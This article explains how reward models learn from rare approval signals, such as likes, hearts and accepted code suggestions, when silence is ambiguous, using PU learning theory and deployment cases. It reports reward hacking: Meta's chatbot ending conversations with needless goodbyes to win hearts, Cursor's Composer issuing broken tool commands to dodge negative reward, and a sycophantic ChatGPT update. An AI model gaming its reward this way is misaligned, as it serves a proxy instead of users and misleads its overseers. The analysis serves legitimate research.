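# Learning rewards when silence is ambiguous between disapproval and indifference

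## Silence in feedback data and how rewards are learned from it

A chat assistant shows a "like" button under each answer. Users can press it when they are pleased, but most of the time they just type the next question or close the window. The company that runs the assistant logs these exchanges and wants to train on them so that later answers resemble the ones people approve of. A like is fairly easy to interpret, but the absence of one is harder, because the user may have disliked the answer or may have been content with it and seen no reason to press the button.

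The problem is older than chat assistants. Search engines have long learned from clicks, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) warned against treating a click as a sign of relevance and a missing click as a sign of irrelevance, because the order of the results strongly influences where people click. Similarly, medical records list diagnosed diseases, but a patient whose record does not mention diabetes may still have it. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) survey methods for such cases, known as positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which train a classifier from known positives and an unlabeled mix of positives and negatives.

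### How rare feedback is, and why people stay silent

In four deployed AI systems, silence makes up roughly 97% or more of the feedback data. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. The 372 developers sampled produced about 36,000 turns of conversation between March and May 2025, and pressed thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of the reports produced by Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted heart-shaped "Love" reactions on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. *How Well Does AI-Generated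 Feedback Work?* (2026) studied a tool that comments on English learners' essays, and found likes or dislikes on about 3% of the comments that students viewed. These rates can't be ranked against each other because their denominators differ (turns, reports, messages and comments viewed).

Silence has at least four causes. The user may disapprove of the answer, be indifferent to it, be satisfied but not bother to say so, or never have read it.

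Unspoken satisfaction is probably common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that only 1.25% of user messages are positive remarks, since people often end a conversation once they are satisfied. Nam and colleagues also estimated that about 7% of the messages developers typed after an answer were negative and about 1% were positive. They suggest this is because users may need to complain to get a better answer but often don't need to give compliments. A satisfied user also has to interrupt their work to react.

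In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow a similar trade-off from organizational psychology, in which people give detailed feedback only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the mental effort, time and social downsides. They interviewed 16 regular users of chat assistants and identified four barriers, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They also cite a count of about a million ChatGPT conversations, under 4% of which contained any feedback. The interviews concern feedback in words, though. Clicking takes much less effort, so the barriers probably account for missing explanations better than missing likes.

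Users sometimes leave output unread. In the essay tool, 49.76% of students never opened the tab that held the grammar comments. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track where 59 paid workers looked while they questioned chat models. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and went back, and some barely read the response. These workers had to rate each answer before they could ask the next question. Ordinary users don't have to, so they probably read no more carefully.

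Indifference is the hardest cause to observe. As *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out, users who give a thumbs up or down to answers from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, are a self-selected group. They may do so mostly when an answer was notably helpful or notably bad. If so, nearly all lukewarm reactions are recorded as silence. None of these studies can separate the silences in a log by cause, because all four causes leave the same entry.

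### From feedback to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train a model on people's judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect data on what people prefer and use it to train a reward model, a second model that takes a response and returns a score. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, against that score. The policy produces outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes much the same process, except that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals.

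During this training, the reward model scores the new outputs in place of users. If it has learned to give some kind of good answer low scores because people tend to stay silent after it, the policy will learn to produce fewer answers of that kind.

Developers know that a reward model is only an approximation, and they rarely maximize its score alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: the policy may come to exploit the reward model's errors. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point. Write r for the reward model's score, π for the policy and π₀ for the model from which training starts. Training then maximizes

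average score r of the outputs of π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under π and under π₀. Suppose the starting model would give a certain output 1% of the time and the policy now gives it 2% of the time. The log ratio is ln 2, about 0.69, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that output's score by about 0.07. An output whose probability hasn't changed gets no penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

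How much silence matters depends on the form of the feedback. In pairwise comparison, the standard form, an annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is then trained to give the preferred output a higher score than the rejected one. Silence is rare in this kind of data because the annotator's job is to choose.

Users press thumbs up or thumbs down only when they choose to, but the thumbs-down button still gives developers some definite negative verdicts, however few. OpenAI added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update, and noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

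One-sided feedback shows approval, through signals such as a like, a heart, a copied paragraph or a shared itinerary, but gives users no corresponding way to record disapproval. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study signals from normal use, such as copying. They point out that a user may read a useful response and not copy it, so "not copied" cannot serve as a label for "bad". Even a system with two buttons can produce nearly one-sided feedback, as in the essay tool, where 92% of the ratings were likes.

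Han and colleagues at Meta used a one-sided signal in production. They labeled a response 1 if it had received a Love reaction and 0 if it had not, whatever the reason for the silence. They then trained a classifier to predict the reaction and used its output as one of three rewards in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### The notation and the basic identity

Let x be a response, meaning a prompt and its output. In robotics, x would be a state or a trajectory. Latent approval y is 1 if the person was satisfied with x and 0 if not. Recorded approval s is 1 if the log contains an approving signal for x and 0 if not. Silence is s = 0, whatever the cause.

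The four causes of silence do not fit neatly into a yes-or-no y. An indifferent person was not satisfied, so indifference falls under y = 0, although it is much milder than disapproval. For unread answers, a workable convention is to let y be the verdict the person would have reached if they had read the answer. Inattention then becomes one more reason why approval goes unrecorded.

Four further quantities describe how y and s relate. Apart from p(x), the symbols are those of the survey by Bekker and Davis.

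- The approval probability p(x) = P(y=1|x) is the probability that a person is satisfied with x. A reward model should learn this.
- The propensity e(x) = P(s=1|y=1, x) is the probability that an approved response gets a recorded approval.
- The class prior α = P(y=1) is the share of all responses that people in fact approve of.
- The label frequency c = P(s=1|y=1) is the share of approved responses that get a recorded approval. It equals the average of e(x) over those responses.

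The scheme rests on one assumption, that nobody records approval of a response they do not approve of. In practice fingers slip, and Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, so this is an idealization. Granting it, split the chance of a recorded approval according to whether the person was satisfied:

P(s=1|x) = p(x)e(x) + (1 − p(x)) · P(s=1|y=0, x).

The final factor is zero by assumption, which removes the second product. What remains is

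P(s=1|x) = p(x)e(x).

A response gets a like when someone approves of it and acts on that approval. Applied to all responses, without conditioning on x, the same argument gives P(s=1) = αc. Wang and colleagues write the relation for a single response, as the product of a hidden preference and a hidden decision to act. They later sort responses into four groups by those two variables.

Anyone who has the log can count the share of responses with a like and train a model to estimate P(s=1|x), but the log alone can't separate how often people approve from how often they record their approval. Suppose that 3% of some kind of response gets a like. People may approve of 60% of these responses and record one approval in twenty, approve of 30% and record one in ten, or approve of only 3% and record every approval. The log would look the same in each case. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data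 under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) makes the same point about a single example, which may be unlabeled because it has a low probability of being positive or because it has a low probability of being labeled. Telling these explanations apart requires a further assumption or outside knowledge of α.

### A worked example

If 6,000 of 10,000 responses satisfy the people who receive them, and those people record their approval 5% of the time, then α = 0.6 and c = 0.05.

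| | Approval recorded (s = 1) | Silence (s = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory (y = 1) | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 |
| Not satisfactory (y = 0) | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The developer sees only the bottom row, which has 300 approvals (αc = 3% of the log) and 9,700 silences. Of those silences, 5,700 (58.8%) are hidden approvals, responses that people approved of without giving feedback. If the developer counts silence as disapproval, each hidden approval becomes a false negative.

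Before looking at the log, one would have given any response a 60% chance of being satisfactory. After learning that it got no like, one should give it 58.8%. At this label frequency, then, silence carries almost no information. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

P(y=1|s=0, x) = p(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − p(x)e(x)).

With p(x) = 0.6 and e(x) = 0.05, the share of hidden approvals among the silences is 0.57/0.97, or 58.8%, as in the example. If people recorded 90% of their approvals, the same formula would give 0.06/0.46, or 13%, and silence would be fairly strong evidence against a response. The result therefore depends heavily on e(x). The example's 5% and 60% are invented, but together they imply that 3% of responses get a like, which is on the high side for deployed assistants. At Meta's rate of 0.1%, still assuming 60% approval, the share would be practically 60%.

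### One log, or two sets of data

Data of this kind arise in two ways, and the arithmetic differs slightly between them. A like button produces a single log in which some of the approved responses are labeled. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario in their survey, and the example above belongs to it. In the case-control scenario, someone collects positives from one source and an unlabeled pool from another. For example, a developer might have 300 answers that testers marked as good and take 10,000 answers without feedback from current traffic.

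Nobody has removed the labeled positives from the separate pool, so if people approve of 60% of the traffic, 60% of the pool is satisfactory, compared with 58.8% of the silences in the log. The gap is small only because likes are so rare. If users had recorded half of their approvals, the log would contain 3,000 likes and 7,000 silences, and 3,000 of the silences, or 43%, would be hidden approvals, while 60% of the pool would still be satisfactory. The survey therefore defines α in the case-control scenario as the share of positives in the unlabeled pool. In that scenario, the label frequency c depends on how many positives the developer chose to collect and no longer describes how often users record their approval. Formulas and software made for one scenario need to be converted before they can be used in the other.

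### Two assumptions about who gets a like

Most PU methods assume that labeled examples are selected completely at random (SCAR). The propensity e(x) then equals a constant c for every approved response, so the liked responses are a random sample of all the responses people approved of. This gives P(s=1|x) = c·p(x), so ranking responses by their probability of getting a like gives the same order as ranking them by p(x). The assumption comes from the case-control scenario, where it is often reasonable because whoever collects the positives can try to sample them evenly, whereas users pressing a like button aren't trying to do that.

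Selected at random (SAR), which Bekker and Davis introduced in 2018, is a weaker assumption. It allows e(x) to vary only with the observed features of x. Whether someone clicks on an advertisement depends partly on its position on the page, and whether a sick person sees a doctor depends partly on how severe the symptoms are. For assistants, Wang and colleagues contrast factual questions, where people copy a good answer to keep it, with open-ended chat, where they rarely copy anything, however satisfied they are. SAR allows for these influences if the data include the position, severity or type of question, but not for influences missing from the data, such as a user's hurry or mood.

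The totals in a log are not enough to determine which assumption holds. Suppose the 10,000 responses divide evenly into factual answers and casual chat, with 3,000 satisfactory responses in each half. Suppose also that people record 8% of their approvals of factual answers and 2% of their approvals of chat. The log then has 240 likes on factual answers and 60 on chat, so the totals are again 300 likes and 9,700 silences, and c is still 5%. But a model that learns to predict likes would score factual answers four times as high as chat on average, although people approve of both equally often.

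### Four positions on silence

Researchers and developers have handled silent responses in four ways. The first is to count silence as disapproval and train the reward model to predict s as though it were y. The second is to treat silent responses as unlabeled and correct the training for the approvals hidden among them, which requires a value for α, c or e(x). The third is to leave out the silent responses and learn from the recorded approvals alone, using a one-class method. The fourth is to infer what a silence means from the person's feedback habits, since silence from someone who likes nearly every good answer is far stronger evidence of disapproval than silence from someone who has never pressed the button.

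## The case for counting silence as disapproval

The simplest way to handle silence is to label it 0 and train an ordinary classifier. In the running example, that gives 300 responses labeled 1 and 9,700 labeled 0, and 5,700 of the zeros are wrong. A reward model trained on these labels can still be useful if it gives better responses higher scores, and under fairly broad conditions the wrong zeros don't change that order. The developer also doesn't need to estimate α or c, which can't be estimated from the log alone.

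### Why wrong labels can leave the order intact

Classifiers of this kind usually train on cross-entropy loss. Take all responses of some kind x, let q be the share of them that got a like, and let g be the classifier's output for x. The loss is −ln g for each liked response and −ln(1 − g) for each silent one, so the average loss is

−q ln g − (1 − q) ln(1 − g).

This is smallest at g = q, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the output approaches P(s=1|x), the chance that x gets a like. A developer can label silence 0 without believing that silent users disapproved, because the zeros only serve to estimate how often people press the button.

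Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what this implies under SCAR. Because e(x) is then always c,

g(x) = c · p(x), and so p(x) = g(x)/c.

The proof takes a few lines, but Elkan and Noto reported that nobody had published it before, perhaps because earlier researchers had not treated the labeling itself as a random variable.

With c = 0.05, a response that 90% of people would approve of scores 0.045, and one that 30% would approve of scores 0.015. Both scores are low because no response can score above 0.05. Their ratio is still the correct three to one, since both responses lose 95% of their approvals to silence. A developer who only wants to rank responses can therefore use g unchanged, but one who wants yes-or-no verdicts has to lower the usual threshold of 0.5 to 0.5c, which is 0.025 here.

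The developer needs c to recover p(x) itself. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging g over held-out labeled examples. They tested this on 500 artificial positives and 1,000 negatives, with 20% of the positives labeled, and got 0.193 from 20 held-out labeled examples, against a true value of 0.2. But the estimator assumes that p(x) = 1 for every labeled example, which is doubtful for likes because the same answer can please one user and annoy another. If p(x) were 0.6 for every response, g would average 0.03 and the developer would underestimate c by 40%. The ranking wouldn't change, because dividing every score by the same wrong number doesn't reorder them.

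The method needs a lot of data. Suppose people approve of 60% of one kind of answer and 50% of another. At c = 0.05, 3% of the first kind and 2.5% of the second get likes, and a developer needs roughly 8,600 answers of each kind for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. With a true verdict on every answer, about 200 of each would be enough. The method needs so many answers because likes are rare, so other methods that rely on the same likes have this problem too.

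### When the chance of a like varies

SCAR is implausible for a like button, but ranking responses requires only a weaker assumption. One such assumption is that people who approve of a response are more likely to record their approval when the response is more widely approved of.

*Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a condition of this type. It defines the probabilistic gap of an example as P(y=1|x) − P(y=0|x), which equals 2p(x) − 1, and assumes that positives with a larger gap are more likely to get a label, because examples close to the boundary between the two classes are harder to label. Since the gap rises with p(x), e(x) must rise with p(x) too, so ranking examples by the product p(x)e(x) gives the same order as ranking by p(x). Bekker and Davis suggest that many applications satisfy this naturally, since diseases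 with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose and people click more on advertisements that interest them more. Something similar may hold for chat assistants, since an answer that pleases nearly everyone probably also delights a larger share of the people it pleases, and delighted users seem the most likely to press a heart.

In this case, the scores are no longer proportional to p(x), so dividing by a constant doesn't recover it. If e(x) = 0.1 · p(x), the response with 90% approval scores 0.081 and the one with 30% approval scores 0.009, a ratio of nine instead of three. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, 2019) works within a similar limit for biased labels. It learns a score that preserves the order of p(x), then chooses a threshold for that score.

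The ranking can stay the same even if e(x) falls as p(x) rises, so long as e(x) falls by a smaller factor. If two answers have approval probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the ranking reverses only if people record their approval of the better answer less than half as often as their approval of the worse one. If the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.60, an e(x) that is 4% lower for the better answer is enough to reverse it. Counting silence as disapproval is therefore fairly safe for telling good answers from bad ones, but much less safe for ranking answers of similar quality.

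Under another condition, e can vary by any amount between prompts but must be the same for every answer to a given prompt. Then g(x) = p(x)e(u), where u is the prompt. In the earlier example, where people record 8% of their approvals of factual answers and 2% of their approvals of chat, we can suppose that each prompt has one good answer (p = 0.8) and one poor one (p = 0.4).

| | Good answer | Poor answer |
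|---|---|---|
| Factual prompt | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| Chat prompt | 0.016 | 0.008 |

In reinforcement learning, users choose the prompts and the policy only chooses among possible answers to each one. The good answer scores higher on both prompts, so training favors it. A ranking of the whole log would be badly wrong, because the poor factual answer scores twice as high as the good chat answer, but reinforcement learning doesn't use that ranking. The gap between the good and poor answers is smaller for chat, so training favors the good answer less strongly there. A developer can avoid this by using ln g as the reward, because ln g = ln p(x) + ln e(u) and ln e(u) is the same for every answer to the prompt.

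This is probably the best argument for the position, since much of the variation in e seems to come from what people use the assistant for. The condition fails if a feature of the answer, such as its tone, prompts people to react without making the answer better. Meta's experience suggests this happens.

### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues chose Love reactions as their training signal partly because these reactions were linked to retention, which they defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first use. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's first-day rate of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. Although the analysis included some statistical controls, these are correlations, and happier users may both stay longer and send more Love reactions.

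Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, as the reward model. They used one million responses, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Love reactions are so rare that a random million responses would have contained only about 1,000, so they upsampled responses with a Love reaction to 10% of the data, or 100,000 examples.

Upsampling changes the scores in a predictable way. Suppose a developer keeps a fraction a of the liked responses and a fraction b of the silent ones, choosing at random within each group. For responses of kind x with a like rate of q, the odds of a like were q/(1 − q) before and are aq/(b(1 − q)) afterwards. Taking logarithms gives

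new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(a/b).

The added term doesn't depend on x, so it raises every response's log-odds by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. At Meta, the overall odds went from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111, which adds about 4.7 to every log-odds. A response with a 0.1% chance of a Love reaction now scores 10%, and one with a 0.2% chance scores about 18%. The developer can recover the original probabilities by subtracting 4.7 from the log-odds.

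The resulting model predicted reactions well. On conversations that took place after the training data ended, it scored responses with a Love reaction higher than responses without one 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for Love reactions, on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in live tests.

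The score then served as a reward in reinforcement learning, alongside two reward models trained on experts' pairwise comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For each prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced four candidate answers, and training used the one with the highest combined reward, so it only ever compared answers to the same prompt. The helpfulness and safety rewards kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on Love varied. Each of the three resulting models then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

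| Weight on Love | Love reactions, live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change in the answers was a more cheerful tone.

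The last column records reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest Love weight began ending conversations without reason, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both Love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A warm goodbye probably raises e(x) without raising p(x) much. That breaks the prompt-only condition, because the difference lies in the answer.

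The rate of Love reactions is αc, so a live test doesn't reveal whether users approved of more answers (a higher α) or expressed their approval more often (a higher c). The test shows that a reward model trained with silence as 0 can increase recorded approval, but it is weaker evidence about satisfaction, especially as the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

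Refusals caused a different problem. Users rarely send a heart to an assistant that has declined their request, even when it was right to decline, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only marginally. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. Better handling of silence might not have helped. Many users really are dissatisfied with a refusal, and for them the 0 is an accurate record of an opinion that the developer doesn't want to maximize.

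In this kind of training, the liked and silent responses come from different conversations, but the reward model later has to compare answers to the same prompt. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters, using a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses. They kept one response at random from each pair, labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not, and trained a classifier on these labels. Its accuracy at picking the preferred response in new pairs was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew. The zeros in this experiment were real rejections, so it doesn't test the effect of approvals hidden among the zeros.

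### Pairing approved with silent responses

A developer can also build pairs out of the log by treating each liked response as the winner over some silent one. Recommender systems have long worked this way. *BPR* (2012) presents a method called Bayesian Personalized Ranking for data such as purchases, where a missing purchase may mean that the customer doesn't want the item or that they might still buy it later. The method trains a model to score each item that a user chose above the items that the user didn't. In the form given by *Neural Collaborative Ranking* (2018), and leaving out a term that limits the size of the parameters, the loss for an approved response x₁ and a silent response x₀ is

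−ln σ(r(x₁) − r(x₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The loss shrinks as the approved response's score, r(x₁), rises above the score of the response that received silence. Developers commonly use the same formula to train reward models on annotators' comparisons, so they can use existing software to train on these pairs.

In the running example, 58.8% of the pairs rank one satisfactory response above another for no good reason. Under SCAR, the liked response and the silent one in these pairs are both random draws from the satisfactory responses, so any two satisfactory responses are equally likely to appear in either order. These pairs therefore pull the scores of satisfactory responses together. The other 41.2% correctly rank a satisfactory response above an unsatisfactory one, and they determine the order of the scores.

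We can calculate how much the scores shrink. Suppose one of two responses, A and B, got a like and the other got silence. The odds that A is the liked one equal A's odds of getting a like divided by B's. The loss is smallest when the scores match these odds, which means that r(x) equals the log-odds of a like plus a constant. For responses with 90% and 30% approval, the scores would differ by 3.04 if every user gave a verdict, and the model would put the chance that the first beats the second at 95%. With likes at c = 0.05, the order is still right, but the difference falls to 1.13 and the chance to 76%.

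The ordinary classifier ends up with the same log-odds, so in the long run pairing needs the same assumptions. But pairing also lets the developer choose what to hold fixed. Bayesian Personalized Ranking compares items within one user's history, so it matters little that some users buy far more than others. Pairing answers to the same prompt would similarly remove differences between prompts, but an assistant usually gives one answer per prompt, so its log contains few such pairs. A developer who pairs across prompts instead will often compare a liked factual answer with a chat reply that got no feedback, and the reward model will partly learn to score factual answers above chat.

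### Zero reward for unlabeled robot data

In robotics, "silence" often means that nobody had time to label the data. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded behavior without new trials, and it needs a reward for each recorded step. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabeled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible value. In simulated tasks with doors and drawers, the average success rate was 56%, compared with 33% when they trained on the labeled data alone and 41% when they used a learned reward model to fill in the missing rewards. Giving zeros worked better even though the zeros were not mostly correct, since about 60% of the unlabeled data succeeded at the task.

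Part of the explanation is the Elkan and Noto result in another form. If the labeled steps are a random sample of all the steps, filling in zeros multiplies the average reward of every action by the same fraction, so the best action stays the best. But Yu and colleagues also found improvements when the labeled and unlabeled data were very different. The table gives their scores for a simulated one-legged hopping robot (higher is better). The data came from expert, medium or random behavior, with 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones.

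| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zero reward for the rest | True reward for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

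In most rows the zeros do nearly as well as the true rewards, which suggests that the rewards on the unlabeled data mattered little. The zeros clearly fail only when medium labeled data is combined with random unlabeled data. They cut the score there from 28.7 to 9.9, although true rewards would have raised it. Yu and colleagues attribute this to unlabeled data that was neither good enough nor varied enough to make up for the false rewards. Keeping only the unlabeled steps that looked most valuable for the task raised the score to 33.2.

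The same experiments are less encouraging for anyone training a reward model. Two of the competing methods, VICE and RCE, train a classifier with the unlabeled data as negatives and then use it to label that data. This is closer to what Meta did than assigning a flat reward of zero. On the door and drawer tasks they averaged 21.5% and 0.7%, both worse than ignoring the unlabeled data. Yu and colleagues suspect that the learned rewards were wrong on unfamiliar steps.

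A year later, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offered a broader explanation. They trained several offline algorithms on dozens of standard datasets with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. The policies often performed well anyway, and sometimes beat policies trained on the true reward. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they penalize actions that lead away from the recorded data. The recordings also tend to favor good behavior, for example because recording stops when the robot falls. A policy that stays close to such data will keep the robot upright whatever the reward. Good results with zero rewards on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that zero was a reasonable guess.

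Li and colleagues add that online reinforcement learning, where the policy tries new behavior, lacks this protection. Chat assistants usually train on fresh outputs from the policy, so the robotics results probably transfer poorly to them, though the KL penalty offers some similar protection.

More recent work has moved toward learning rewards and estimating them cautiously. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) still call the zero-reward method surprisingly effective despite its bias, but they build on a different one. They fit a reward model to the labeled steps, subtract a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty, and replace any negative result with zero. An unlabeled step unlike anything in the labeled data gets a reward at or near zero, much as it would under Yu and colleagues' method, while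 a step similar to known successes keeps most of its estimated reward.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

The case for counting silence as disapproval is strongest when people nearly always signal their approval. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model behind Tab on these decisions, which come from more than 400 million requests a day.

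In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is q, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when q is above 25%. The policy thus learns to make a suggestion only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of, for instance, the size of the suggestion.

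The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed for the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so on balance the model had cut suggestions that programmers would have turned down.

A missing Tab press is much better evidence of disapproval than a missing like. Pressing a like button does nothing for the user, but pressing Tab saves the programmer from typing the code, so a programmer who wants the suggestion has a reason to accept it. The propensity e(x) is presumably high, so few ignored suggestions would be hidden approvals, though some would be, as when a fast typist finishes the line before noticing the suggestion.

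Those remaining cases matter more here than they would for a ranking, because the policy can choose to show nothing. It shows a suggestion only if the score clears a fixed bar, which depends on the level of the score as well as the order. If programmers accept only 80% of the suggestions they would welcome, a bar of 25% acceptance amounts to a bar of 31% approval, and the model will hold back some suggestions the developer meant it to show. If they accepted only 5%, no suggestion could reach the bar.

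Cursor's later work also shows a danger of the alternative, discarding cases that lack a clear verdict. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training Composer, the company's coding agent, on users' reactions. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward. Counting the broken commands as negatives fixed the problem. A policy can exploit any type of output that never receives a low score, and labeling silence 0 prevents it from exploiting outputs that draw no response. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a broken command is a visible fault, whereas a silent user may have been happy.

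## The case for treating silence as unlabeled and correcting for it

Counting silence as disapproval can rank responses correctly, but it makes their scores far too low. This is harmless if the developer only compares answers to the same prompt. It matters if the developer compares the score with a fixed threshold, as Cursor does for code suggestions, or adds it to a safety reward with fixed weights, as Meta did. PU learning tries to estimate p(x) itself by subtracting the part of the classifier's apparent error that comes from good responses in the unlabeled pool.

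The correction can also improve the ranking. A neural network trained with silence as 0 may memorize the liked examples or identify them by irrelevant features that reveal their source, and PU training can discourage this. The clearest evidence comes from robotics, where the unlabeled data is often the behavior of the agent being trained.

### Estimating the error on bad responses that nobody has labeled

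Suppose a developer has some known approvals and an unlabeled pool, which is a random sample of all responses. A classifier gives each response a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and a loss function measures how far the score is from a label. Four averages matter:

- K₁ is the average loss on the known approvals when their label is 1.
- K₀ is the average loss on the same known approvals when their label is 0.
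- U₀ is the average loss on the pool when every label in it is 0.
- N₀ is the average loss on the unsatisfactory responses, whose correct label is 0.

The developer can calculate K₁, K₀ and U₀, but not N₀, because nobody has marked which responses are unsatisfactory. The goal is a low average loss under the true labels, which statisticians call the risk:

risk = αK₁ + (1 − α)N₀.

The pool gives a way around the missing N₀. A share α of it is satisfactory and the rest is not, so

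U₀ = αK₀ + (1 − α)N₀.

Moving one term to the other side gives

(1 − α)N₀ = U₀ − αK₀.

The error on the unseen bad responses therefore equals the error on the whole pool, scored as bad, minus α times the error on the good responses scored as bad. Putting this into the risk gives a formula with no unknown losses:

risk = αK₁ + U₀ − αK₀.

The formula is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true risk. But it requires a value for α, and it requires SCAR because the known approvals stand in for all the responses people approve of. If people are more likely to click the like button for some kinds of answers they approve of than for others, both K₁ and K₀ will be distorted.

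With cross-entropy loss, training on this formula recovers p(x). For each response of kind x in the pool, the known approvals carry a total weight of p(x) once the developer multiplies them by α. The loss per pool response is then

−p(x) ln f − ln(1 − f) + p(x) ln(1 − f) = −p(x) ln f − (1 − p(x)) ln(1 − f),

which is smallest at f = p(x). A response that 90% of people would approve of now scores 0.9, instead of the earlier 0.045.

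A wrong α multiplies every score by the ratio of the value used to the true value. If the true value is 0.6 and the developer uses 0.5, all scores shrink by a sixth but keep their order. If the developer uses 0.7, the scores grow by a sixth, and every response with p(x) above 0.86 is capped at 1, so the model can no longer rank those responses against each other.

In a single log, a developer who knows α, and therefore c, can instead use Elkan and Noto's method, which divides the ordinary classifier's output by c. The two methods agree with unlimited data. The PU formula's advantages are that it can grade any yes-or-no classifier, however it was trained, and provides a way to address memorization when data is limited.

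### Grading a classifier without any dislikes

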